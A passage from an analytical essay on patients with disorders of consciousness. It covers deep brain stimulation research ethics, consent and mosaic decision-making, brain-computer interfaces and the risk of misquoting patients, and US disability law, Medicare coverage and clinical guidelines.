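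*Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Choi, Levine and colleagues, 2026) has since reported better recall of personal memories after traumatic brain injury. Families can learn little from these findings about a relative who can barely follow a command.

For such patients the evidence comes from scattered small studies, including the Amsterdam study *Clinical and neurophysiological effects of central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Arnts, Tewarie and colleagues, 2022). The 2024 review *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports that 58 of 145 patients (40%) improved on a behavioural scale, with results in individual studies ranging from four of 14 patients to four of eight. Those rates don't show how many would have improved without electrodes, and a patient whose score rises may still be far from able to produce a sentence.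 The results justify further trials but don't yet support a right to the operation.

### Research on someone who cannot consent

Further trials need participants, but the people who could gain most from them cannot volunteer. Greg took part in a phase I trial, which tested safety, offered him only a hypothetical benefit and carried more than minimal risk. Fins, who designed the trial's ethical framework, spent ten years on the problem of enrolling people who cannot volunteer.

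Fins mainly argues that critics confused consent with the principle behind it, respect for persons. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of ethical principles for American research, requires investigators to respect persons, which they usually do by asking for consent. Operating on a man over his objection would plainly violate that principle. But when a man can't consent and the operation might allow him to take part in decisions, a consent requirement meant to respect him denies him that chance.

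On its own, the goal of restoring agency would justify too much, because almost any risky experiment on an unconscious or confused person could have that goal. So Fins's defence of the study depends heavily on his other argument, that the risks were proportionate. Surgeons already used deep brain stimulation routinely for Parkinson's disease. Unlike a lobotomy, it doesn't work by destroying tissue, and doctors can turn it off. The study also needed a surrogate's authorisation and the approval of several ethics boards and the US Food and Drug Administration. Fins concedes that he was fortunate, and that after a bad outcome he might not have been a guest on the podcast.

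Fins also wrote into the protocol that if a participant regained the capacity to decide, the researchers had to ask him again for consent. Greg never regained that capacity. But one afternoon after the trial, while the team was adjusting his stimulator, a therapist saw that he was tired and asked whether he wanted to stop. Greg said "Yes", and Fins wrote down the time. Fins calls this assent and dissent, which is less than consent, because Greg could answer questions but couldn't ask any.

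Under this rule, a patient who has capacity only while the stimulator is on could ask the doctors to turn it off for good. Once they did, he would no longer have the capacity to change his mind. Before turning it off, they would need to ask him several times over weeks, and agree with him whether they may ever switch it on again to check that he still wants it off.

The 2023 trial avoided these difficulties by admitting only people who could consent for themselves. That was prudent, but if every trial did the same, nobody would learn whether the treatment helps patients like Greg.

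### Whether partial recovery is worse than none

Grant Gillett, a neurosurgeon and philosopher, thought the 2007 study might have harmed the man it was meant to help. Fins quotes his phrase "risk of unacceptable badness" and summarizes him as objecting that the team had made a person more aware of his deficits and of the horror of his situation. A patient who recovers only enough to understand what he has lost could be worse off than before.

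Fins took this seriously, and was frightened when Greg's mother, Corinth Pecco, told him that her son was depressed. She had found Greg crying on one of her visits and asked him why. "I'm crying for Cory," he said. Cory was his brother, who didn't visit him. Fins had known Pecco for a couple of years, but only then learned that Greg also had a daughter who didn't visit.

This scene could support Gillett's argument as well as Fins's. Fins takes it as proof that Greg had returned to his family and could miss his brother, and he warns outside commentators against deciding what the tears meant. When asked whether this had been a good chapter, Greg's mother said it had, because for six years he had not spoken and she could not know how he felt.

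Her answer points to what I think is the weakness in the objection, which is that Greg was already conscious before the operation. He may have missed Cory for years without being able to tell anyone. If so, the electrodes let him express his grief and gave his mother a chance to do something about it. They may also have deepened his grief, and nobody can measure by how much. Hawkins (2026) argues in *Can she hear me?* that suffering in these patients goes beyond physical pain to existential distress, which carers often overlook. This distress is at least harder to overlook when a patient can say why he is crying.

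Fins also took comfort in being able to turn the stimulator off, but doing so might take away Greg's speech and leave the sadness. The objection gives researchers a reason to plan for depression before they operate, and to treat a patient's own judgment of his recovery, once he can give one, as a main outcome of the trial.

### Mosaic decisionmaking

The law usually treats capacity as all or nothing. A patient who has it makes his own decisions, and a surrogate decides for a patient who doesn't. Someone in Greg's position has preferences and can express some of them, but he can't weigh up an operation, so a strict reading would give his "Yes" no authority. Even people who recover much further can find their families reluctant to let them decide. Fins interviewed participants in the later trial and their relatives, and he describes tension over who should choose, between patients who were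 more willing to take risks and the parents or spouses who had made decisions for them for years.

For patients who have partly recovered, Fins proposes mosaic decisionmaking, in which the patient, a surrogate, the clinicians and an advocate decide together. Andrew Peterson, one of the philosophers who defended spending on these patients as a group, has criticised the idea using the example of a cystoscopy, in which a doctor passes a thin camera through the urethra to examine the bladder.

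Suppose that a man who has recovered some speech has blood in his urine, and says "no" when the urologist proposes the examination. A mosaic decision might go like this:

1. The clinicians check that "no" is what he means. They ask again on another day and reverse the question, so that a man who says "no" to everything would contradict himself.
2. The surrogate explains how the answer fits the person he was. Perhaps he always avoided doctors, or perhaps he never missed an appointment.
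3. The urologist sets out what could happen if they wait, including a missed cancer, and whether a scan or sedation would make the choice easier.
4. The advocate, who has no stake in the result, makes sure that the others don't dismiss the refusal as a symptom of the injury.
5. They decide together, and come back to the decision if he improves.

Peterson objects that this is paternalistic. The objection has some force, because capacity depends on the decision. A man who can't consent to brain surgery may still understand that he doesn't want a camera in his bladder. If he does, the decision is his, and letting a group outvote him takes it away, even though the process is meant to include him.

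Fins's distinction between assent and consent supplies an answer. Mosaic decision-making is for people who cannot yet decide for themselves. Anyone who regains capacity should then make their own decisions, just as his research rule required the team to go back to the patient for consent. He says that the choice in the later trial, whose participants did have capacity, was legally and ethically theirs. A shared decision gives everyone else more of a voice than the realistic alternative, in which a surrogate decides alone.

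I think this answers the charge in principle, but much depends on whoever tests for capacity, who may be the same doctor who wants to do the cystoscopy. It would help if someone independent did the testing and it was repeated for each significant decision. The group also needs a rule for disagreement, and where waiting is safe, a steady refusal should normally decide the matter.

### When a machine speaks for the patient

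All of this assumes that others know what the patient said. They could hear Greg, but with a covertly conscious patient they would depend on software, so Fins also considers artificial intelligence. In *Neuroethics, Covert Consciousness, and Disability Rights*, Fins and Shulman (2024) see both promise and danger in the technology and want safeguards in place before it spreads.

A program could help with diagnosis by finding a response to commands in an EEG that looks like noise to a doctor. Claassen's group used machine learning in this way in 2019. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's account of that work, Claassen warned that a badly designed test or analysis can mistake artefacts for brain activation.

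On treatment, Fins and Shulman worry that AI-generated speech could misrepresent the thoughts of people who have no other way to communicate. Speech decoders often combine the brain signal with a language model's estimate of which words are likely. Suppose a patient's faint signal favours "stop" over "water" by two to one, but the language model, trained on what patients usually ask for, favours "water" by ten to one. The combined odds are five to one for "water", so the device says "water" in a clear voice. The weaker the signal, the more the output depends on what patients usually ask for.

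A person who can object is fairly safe from being misquoted by a communication device. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, uses an implant that turns his attempts to speak into words from a vocabulary of 125,000 and plays them in a copy of his old voice. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, he can rate each sentence and correct it with a cursor. A covertly conscious patient can't make such corrections, so if a device misquotes him, his family may never find out.

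The systems available to such patients are still much too simple to produce words a patient didn't intend. In October 2026 Claassen's group published a study in the journal *Brain* of 41 unresponsive patients, tested a few days after they entered hospital with acute brain injuries. The patients heard beeps through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to change how fast the beeps came by trying to open and close a hand. A computer analysed their EEG and adjusted the beeps as they tried, while the voice encouraged them. Unlike older tests, this one let patients hear whether they were succeeding and adjust their efforts.

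Thirteen of the 41 patients (32%) controlled a computer with their thoughts, though with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), the thirteen included every patient in whom a separate test had found cognitive motor dissociation. If the system wrongly passed 5% of unconscious patients, we would expect about two of 41 patients with no awareness to pass, so chance is a poor explanation for thirteen. Lenz reports in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (2026) that the patients who succeeded later recovered more often, but that the study took place at a single clinic and the system does not yet allow real conversation.

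The other 28 patients may include people who were asleep, exhausted or unable to follow the instructions. Bodien and colleagues showed that even plainly conscious patients often fail such tests.

In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026), Claassen calls the interface "only a first step" and hopes that patients will eventually use it to report pain or hunger. They would need a distinct signal for "no" as well as for "yes", because a tone that doesn't change could equally mean that the patient has fallen asleep. The interface would also need to be accurate. If it read each answer correctly 80% of the time, a patient who knew every answer would get through the six questions that mark emergence from the minimally conscious state only 26% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the figure is 74%. Asking each question several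 times helps, but less so if the patient is drowsy for the whole session, because drowsiness can affect every repetition.

In a 2010 study that Fins often cites, researchers used fMRI to communicate with a patient whom doctors had considered vegetative. He answered questions about his life by imagining tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". The 2025 review *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* reports that he got five out of six right. Random answers would score at least that well 11% of the time, but the patient also had to produce recognisable patterns of brain activity to answer at all. Few hospitals could offer fMRI for daily conversation, but intensive care units already have EEG equipment at the bedside. UPMC's *New Research Aims to Help Patients with Disorders of Consciousness Communicate* describes a project in Pittsburgh that aims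 to make patients active participants in their own care.

Even a perfect yes-or-no device would not resolve the hardest questions about a patient's say in decisions. Fins commented on the fictional case of Sam, whose mother wants a researcher to use a brain scanner to ask him whether he wants his care to continue. The study's rules allow only questions such as whether the sky is blue. Sam could answer all of these correctly and still have no way to ask what would happen if he answered no to his mother's question.

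## Disability law and the response of courts, guidelines and insurers

John Harmon was 33 when a car accident injured his brain, and his doctors predicted that he would be permanently vegetative. He became minimally conscious, but his father said that the hospital neglected him so badly that he developed a severe bedsore. In *Severe Brain Injury, Disability, and the Law*, Wright, Varsava, Fins and colleagues (2018) argue that cutting Harmon off from home, family and mainstream medicine could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

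Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990 to end discrimination against disabled people. Title II covers state and local government, including public hospitals and Medicaid, the public insurance on which most Americans in long-term care rely. Title III covers private hospitals and nursing homes. An older law, section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, applies to anyone who takes federal money, including hospitals that accept Medicare or Medicaid. The 1990 Act is useful to Fins's argument because it requires reasonable changes to normal practice, so a hospital can break the law by failing to make them.

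### Applying Olmstead to a nursing home

*Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) concerned two women with developmental disabilities and psychiatric disorders who had voluntarily entered a state hospital in Georgia. They remained there after the staff treating them had decided that they could live in the community. The Supreme Court held that needless segregation in an institution is discrimination. Under this rule, known as the integration mandate, a state must provide care in the community if:

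1. its treatment professionals judge that a community placement is appropriate
2. the person does not oppose the move
3. the state can reasonably provide the placement, given its resources and the needs of others with mental disabilities.

In *Disorders of Consciousness and Disability Law* (2020), Fins, Wright and Bagenstos argue that misdiagnosis, untreated pain, inadequate rehabilitation and segregation in chronic care all violate disability law. They want *Olmstead* enforcement to bring patients with these disorders back into mainstream medicine. Samuel Bagenstos had worked on such enforcement at the Justice Department. In a speech there, he called it a central priority of the Obama administration and listed litigation in seven states.

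In *Olmstead Enforcements for Moderate to Severe Brain Injury* (2021), Shapiro, Deb and colleagues, including Fins, apply the ruling to people with hidden consciousness. They consider functional communication central to rejoining a family. They argue that a nursing home isolates a patient both by keeping him there and by failing to provide the rehabilitation that might let him communicate.

*Olmstead* was about a state, but most American nursing homes are private. Wright and colleagues call isolation in a private nursing home a violation "by analogy", through Title III. It may be easier to sue the state over what it pays for. *Olmstead Implementation*, a guide from the housing coalition NLIHC, cites a case in which New York violated the integration mandate by running its system so that thousands of people with mental illness had no option but adult homes. A lawyer could make a similar argument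 against a Medicaid programme that pays for a nursing home bed but not for a nurse at home. KFF's *Olmstead's Role in Community Integration for People with Disabilities Under Medicaid* also lists services for people at risk of entering an institution, so a family might be able to act before the hospital sends the patient to one.

The requirement that clinicians approve the move is a serious obstacle for patients diagnosed as vegetative. The state's own staff supported the move for the women in Georgia, but these patients probably won't have that support. If a patient's doctors think a nursing home suits him, his claim may fail before anyone discusses money. The misdiagnosis that Fins criticizes therefore also protects the institution from a lawsuit. A family can seek an outside assessment, as Nancy Worthen did, but the patients who most need legal help may have nobody to arrange one.

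A patient who can't communicate can't oppose a move out of an institution, but his guardian might. Supported Decisions summarises a 2020 law review article arguing that staying in an institution must be the person's own informed choice, and that a judge should review any guardian's decision to oppose integration.

Even a successful claim can fail for lack of money. In Massachusetts, people with brain injuries brought a class action over their needless confinement in nursing homes. The state settled and promised to move them out, but it couldn't keep the promise and the settlement had to be changed. Wright and colleagues report little material progress. Because the case settled, it also produced no judicial opinion for other patients to rely on.

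They still expect a cost defence to fail in most cases, since many hospitals already own the necessary equipment and much of it is inexpensive. That is plausible for an eye tracker but much less so for round-the-clock home nursing. Private plaintiffs also can't win damages under Title III, only a court order, which gives them and their lawyers less reason to sue.

### Access to rehabilitation and the quality of care

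*Olmstead* let people leave a hospital, but many of Fins's patients need to be admitted to one. Moving patients from a nursing home to a rehabilitation hospital keeps them in an institution, so it counts as integration only if it helps them go home or communicate. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg also wrote in a footnote to her opinion that the ruling does not set a standard of care for medical services. A state can therefore comply with the ruling while providing poor services, as long as it does not discriminate in providing them.

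In *Revisiting the Vegetative State*, an essay published by the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, Chua can more easily challenge exclusion from rehabilitation than bad treatment. She cites the rehabilitation physician John Whyte, who found in 2013 that many hospitals were using a company's admission criteria that restricted inpatient rehabilitation to patients with evidence of consciousness. These criteria kept conscious patients with a vegetative diagnosis out of the units where staff were most likely to discover the mistake.

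Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids criteria that screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary for providing the service. Chua doubts that a rehabilitation hospital could show this without figures for the losses it would otherwise suffer. A hospital might reply that it selects all patients by expected benefit, but that defence is weaker if the criteria rely on a diagnosis that is often wrong.

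Claims about the quality of treatment depend on whether an improvement would "fundamentally alter" the service. Chua thinks regular examinations with a standard scale would only enhance what rehabilitation hospitals already do. She is probably right, but months of additional therapy would be harder to describe that way.

Commentators also disagree about whether unconscious patients count as disabled. Andrew Batavia, a quadriplegic lawyer who helped draft the Act, argued in 2002 that permanently unconscious people lack the human quality that justifies its protection. Chua answers that doctors can't reliably identify who is permanently unconscious, and that patients should not have to prove they are conscious to get the care that might reveal it. Her answer is more convincing for patients whose prognosis is uncertain than for those who have not improved after years of good care, and she accepts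 that doctors may reasonably recommend withdrawing life support at some point.

### Why Wright and colleagues turn to the states

Wright and colleagues consider the federal Constitution a poor basis for these claims. It mostly protects people from government interference, so it offers little to someone who needs a therapist, and it doesn't bind a private nursing home. Courts also tend to defer to laws that treat disabled people differently. In *City of Cleburne* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to give people with intellectual disabilities the stronger protection it gives some other groups. It still struck down the city's permit requirement for a group home because the requirement rested on irrational prejudice.

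Federal special education law has listed traumatic brain injury as a qualifying disability since 1990, so an injured child can claim schooling suited to his needs, but adults have no equivalent right. In *Rehabilitation, Education, and the Integration of Individuals with Severe Brain Injury*, Wright and Fins argue that they should, because rehabilitation develops an injured brain much as school develops a child's. The comparison explains why a few weeks of therapy may be too little, but a court would still need a law that gives adults this right.

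Wright and colleagues recommend using state law, partly because they doubted in 2018 that the Trump administration would make enforcing *Olmstead* a priority. States may also give disabled people more protection than the federal Act does. California requires only that a disability "limit" a major activity, while the federal Act says "substantially limit". Another Californian law gives people with developmental disabilities rights to prompt medical care, social contact and treatment in the least restrictive setting, but its definition excludes people injured after 18. Wright and colleagues reply that the law restates constitutional rights that belong to everyone. Their argument is ingenious, but a judge could easily reject it.

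David Rector's case is a more straightforward success. A stroke in 2009 left him locked in, and he lost his right to vote when a court appointed a conservator for him. In 2016 California changed its law to let people with conservators vote if they could communicate that they wanted to. Rector told the court through an electronic voice that he wanted his voting rights restored immediately. After several hearings, the judge agreed.

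Wright and colleagues also discuss lawsuits against doctors for misdiagnosis. A patient must usually show that his doctor fell below the standard of a reasonable practitioner. This is harder to show when the error rate is high, because an expert witness can call a mistake reasonable if many competent doctors make it. Wright and colleagues want judgments based on published standards instead, as courts might do for a diagnosis of brain death.

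A patient who proves negligence may still be unable to show that he would have recovered with proper care. Many states allow compensation for a lost chance. For example, correct diagnosis and treatment might have given a patient a 30% chance of living independently, which the error cut to 10%. If a jury valued the loss of independence at $5 million, he would receive 20% of that, or $1 million, for the 20-point drop in his chance. In Mississippi he would get nothing, because patients there must show that proper care would have given them a better than even chance of a significantly better outcome.

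### The UN disability convention

In *The Neglect of Persons with Severe Brain Injury in the United States* (2020), Ezer, Wright and Fins draw on the UN disability convention and other human rights agreements. The rights they discuss include health, community, freedom of expression and the benefits of scientific progress. They apply the right to community to a young patient in a nursing home for elderly people, who needs company of his own age as well as contact with his family.

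Their strongest example concerns the right to family. Care for a brain injury can cost so much that some couples divorce to qualify the injured partner for Medicaid without using up the family's assets. The healthy spouse may then lose the legal authority to make the injured partner's medical decisions. One husband who was eventually forced into such a divorce described holding his wife and promising never to abandon her.

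The United States signed the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2009 but has not ratified it, so patients can't enforce it in American courts. Ezer and colleagues use it as a standard for advocacy. They accept that governments may introduce expensive treatments gradually as resources allow. Governments must still provide non-discriminatory access to care immediately and have a plan for introducing the rest. This fits Fins's cheaper demands but gives no patient an immediate right to an implant.

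### Rehabilitation that depends on improvement

Wright and colleagues say that Gabrielle Giffords, the congresswoman who survived a gunshot wound to the head, received extensive rehabilitation only because workers' compensation covered it. Maggie Worthen lost her coverage after two months without visible progress. Tovino (2018) cites similar cases from Fins's book, in which insurers refused or ended coverage for rehabilitation because progress was "too slow".

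*Whither the "Improvement Standard"?* (2016), which Fins wrote with colleagues, explains that this is especially hard on minimally conscious patients because their progress is unpredictable and often doesn't appear as behaviour they can repeat for an examiner. Medicare also generally expects patients in inpatient rehabilitation to manage about three hours of therapy a day, which a patient who is alert for twenty minutes at a time can't do. Fins blames this "three hour rule" too, in slides published by Spaulding Rehabilitation.

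Medicare, the federal insurance for older and some disabled people, never officially required patients to improve, but its contractors often refused claims for those who didn't. De La Mare, in *Federal Jimmo Settlement May Have Coverage Implications, Eventually*, describes claims denied because a patient was "stable, chronic, or not improving". Patients challenged this practice in *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, which the government settled in January 2013. The revised Medicare manual, which the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2023) quotes, bases coverage on whether a patient needs skilled care, even if that care only maintains the patient's condition or slows decline.

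Practice changed more slowly because the people who decide on therapy often didn't know about the settlement. The settlement required the government to educate them, but in August 2016 a federal judge ruled that the government had breached it by giving inaccurate information, according to ECRI's *HHS Provided Inaccurate Education after the Improvement Standard Ended, Judge Rules* (2016). The judge ordered corrective steps in February 2017. In a 2018 survey of providers by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, 40% still hadn't heard of the settlement, and 30% didn't know that coverage doesn't depend on potential for improvement.

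Patients can successfully appeal an insurer's decision to stop covering therapy. The Center for Medicare Advocacy's *Jimmo "Improvement Standard" News* reports the case of a young man whose Medicare plan stopped his physical therapy, saying the recovery period for his brain injury had passed. A judge ruled in 2018 that Medicare covers therapy to maintain his function for as long as he needs it. But he had already lost an earlier appeal, and patients can go without therapy while their families contest a decision.

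*Jimmo* is also of limited use to the patients Fins writes about. A doctor must still consider the therapy medically necessary, and a doctor who believes the patient is permanently unconscious probably won't. Private insurers outside Medicare don't have to follow the settlement. Most disabled people under 65 must receive disability benefits for two years before Medicare covers them, so a newly injured young adult usually depends on other insurance during the months when rehabilitation may matter most.

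### The 2018 guideline

Fins has had more visible success in medicine. In 2018 the American Academy of Neurology and two rehabilitation bodies issued a practice guideline that agrees with much of what he says about diagnosis and care. It recommends that doctors examine patients repeatedly with a standard scale and try to rouse drowsy patients before testing them. Doctors should refer stable patients to specialised rehabilitation teams and treat suspected pain whatever the patient's level of consciousness. They should tell families that adults generally do better if they are minimally conscious or have a traumatic injury. The guideline also replaced the label "permanent" with "chronic", and doctors using the new label should state how long ago the injury happened.

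This endorsement is not fully independent, because Schiff co-wrote the guideline and Fins wrote the accompanying ethics commentary with the neurologist James Bernat. The European guideline of 2020 also recommends repeated standardised examinations, and it is better evidence that other specialists agree because neither Fins nor Schiff was an author. But one can accept these recommendations as good medicine without believing that patients have a civil right to the care they describe.

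Under the European guideline, doctors should consider brain scans and EEG "whenever feasible" for patients who don't follow commands, while under the American one they *may* use them if repeated examinations leave doubt. An American patient's lawyer could therefore criticise a hospital much more easily for not repeating a bedside examination than for not scanning the patient.

In an interview with Kusterbeck (2025), published in *New Data on Brain-Injured Patients Are 'Wake-Up Call' for Clinical Ethicists*, Fins said that testing for covert consciousness was not ready for general clinical use because researchers needed to understand the tests better. Insurers could cite this statement to justify refusing to pay for them. He does want hospitals to take precautions against pain in all unresponsive patients, which requires no scan.

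Farisco, Formisano and colleagues (2023), in *International survey on the implementation of the European and American guidelines*, asked 216 professionals in 40 countries what they actually did. Of those who answered each question:

- 60% said they repeated behavioural assessments
- 75% used the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised
- 18% used brain imaging while asking patients to perform a mental task
- 47% had a specific rehabilitation programme for these patients
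- 87% would treat pain even when unsure whether a patient was conscious.

The researchers recruited largely through specialist societies, and about half the respondents had dropped out by the later questions. Ordinary hospitals and nursing homes probably do worse. The answers suggest that doctors accept the advice on pain more readily than the advice that requires staff, equipment and regular examinations.

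Guidry-Grimes, a bioethicist, shares Fins's concern but doesn't accept all his arguments. Disability advocates are natural allies, but not all of them share his position on the right to die. According to Chua, several disability organisations opposed removing Terri Schiavo's feeding tube because they feared it would set a precedent for ending other disabled people's lives. Fins considers Schiavo's case very different from those of the patients he wants to rescue. Wright and colleagues say people with severe brain injuries remain largely invisible even within the disability movement.

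### Courts and the federal government

By June 2026 the database Scopus listed 31 citations of the paper by Fins and colleagues on disability law, but the argument has had less success in court. In 2018 Wright and colleagues were still hoping for a ruling that would do for severe brain injury what *Olmstead* had done for mental disability. The Massachusetts settlement hadn't provided one. In 2016 the Justice Department found that South Dakota was violating disabled people's rights by placing them in nursing homes when they could have received care in the community. That finding supports Fins's case against needless institutionalisation, but it doesn't establish a right to have one's consciousness recognised.

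The federal government has since become much less supportive of the integration mandate. CHLPI (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, describes an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that gives a detailed strategy for undermining *Olmstead*. CHLPI calls the opinion an invitation to state attorneys general who want to escape the mandate, and expects lawsuits. CHLPI also cites an executive order that favours moving homeless people into long-term institutions through civil commitment.

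*Olmstead* still binds the states, and only the Supreme Court or Congress can change that. But patients can no longer rely on the Justice Department to bring cases for them, as it did under Obama. The state laws that Wright and colleagues recommend could partly make up for this loss in a state like California. They are less likely to help in states that are trying to escape the mandate, where patients may need federal protection most.
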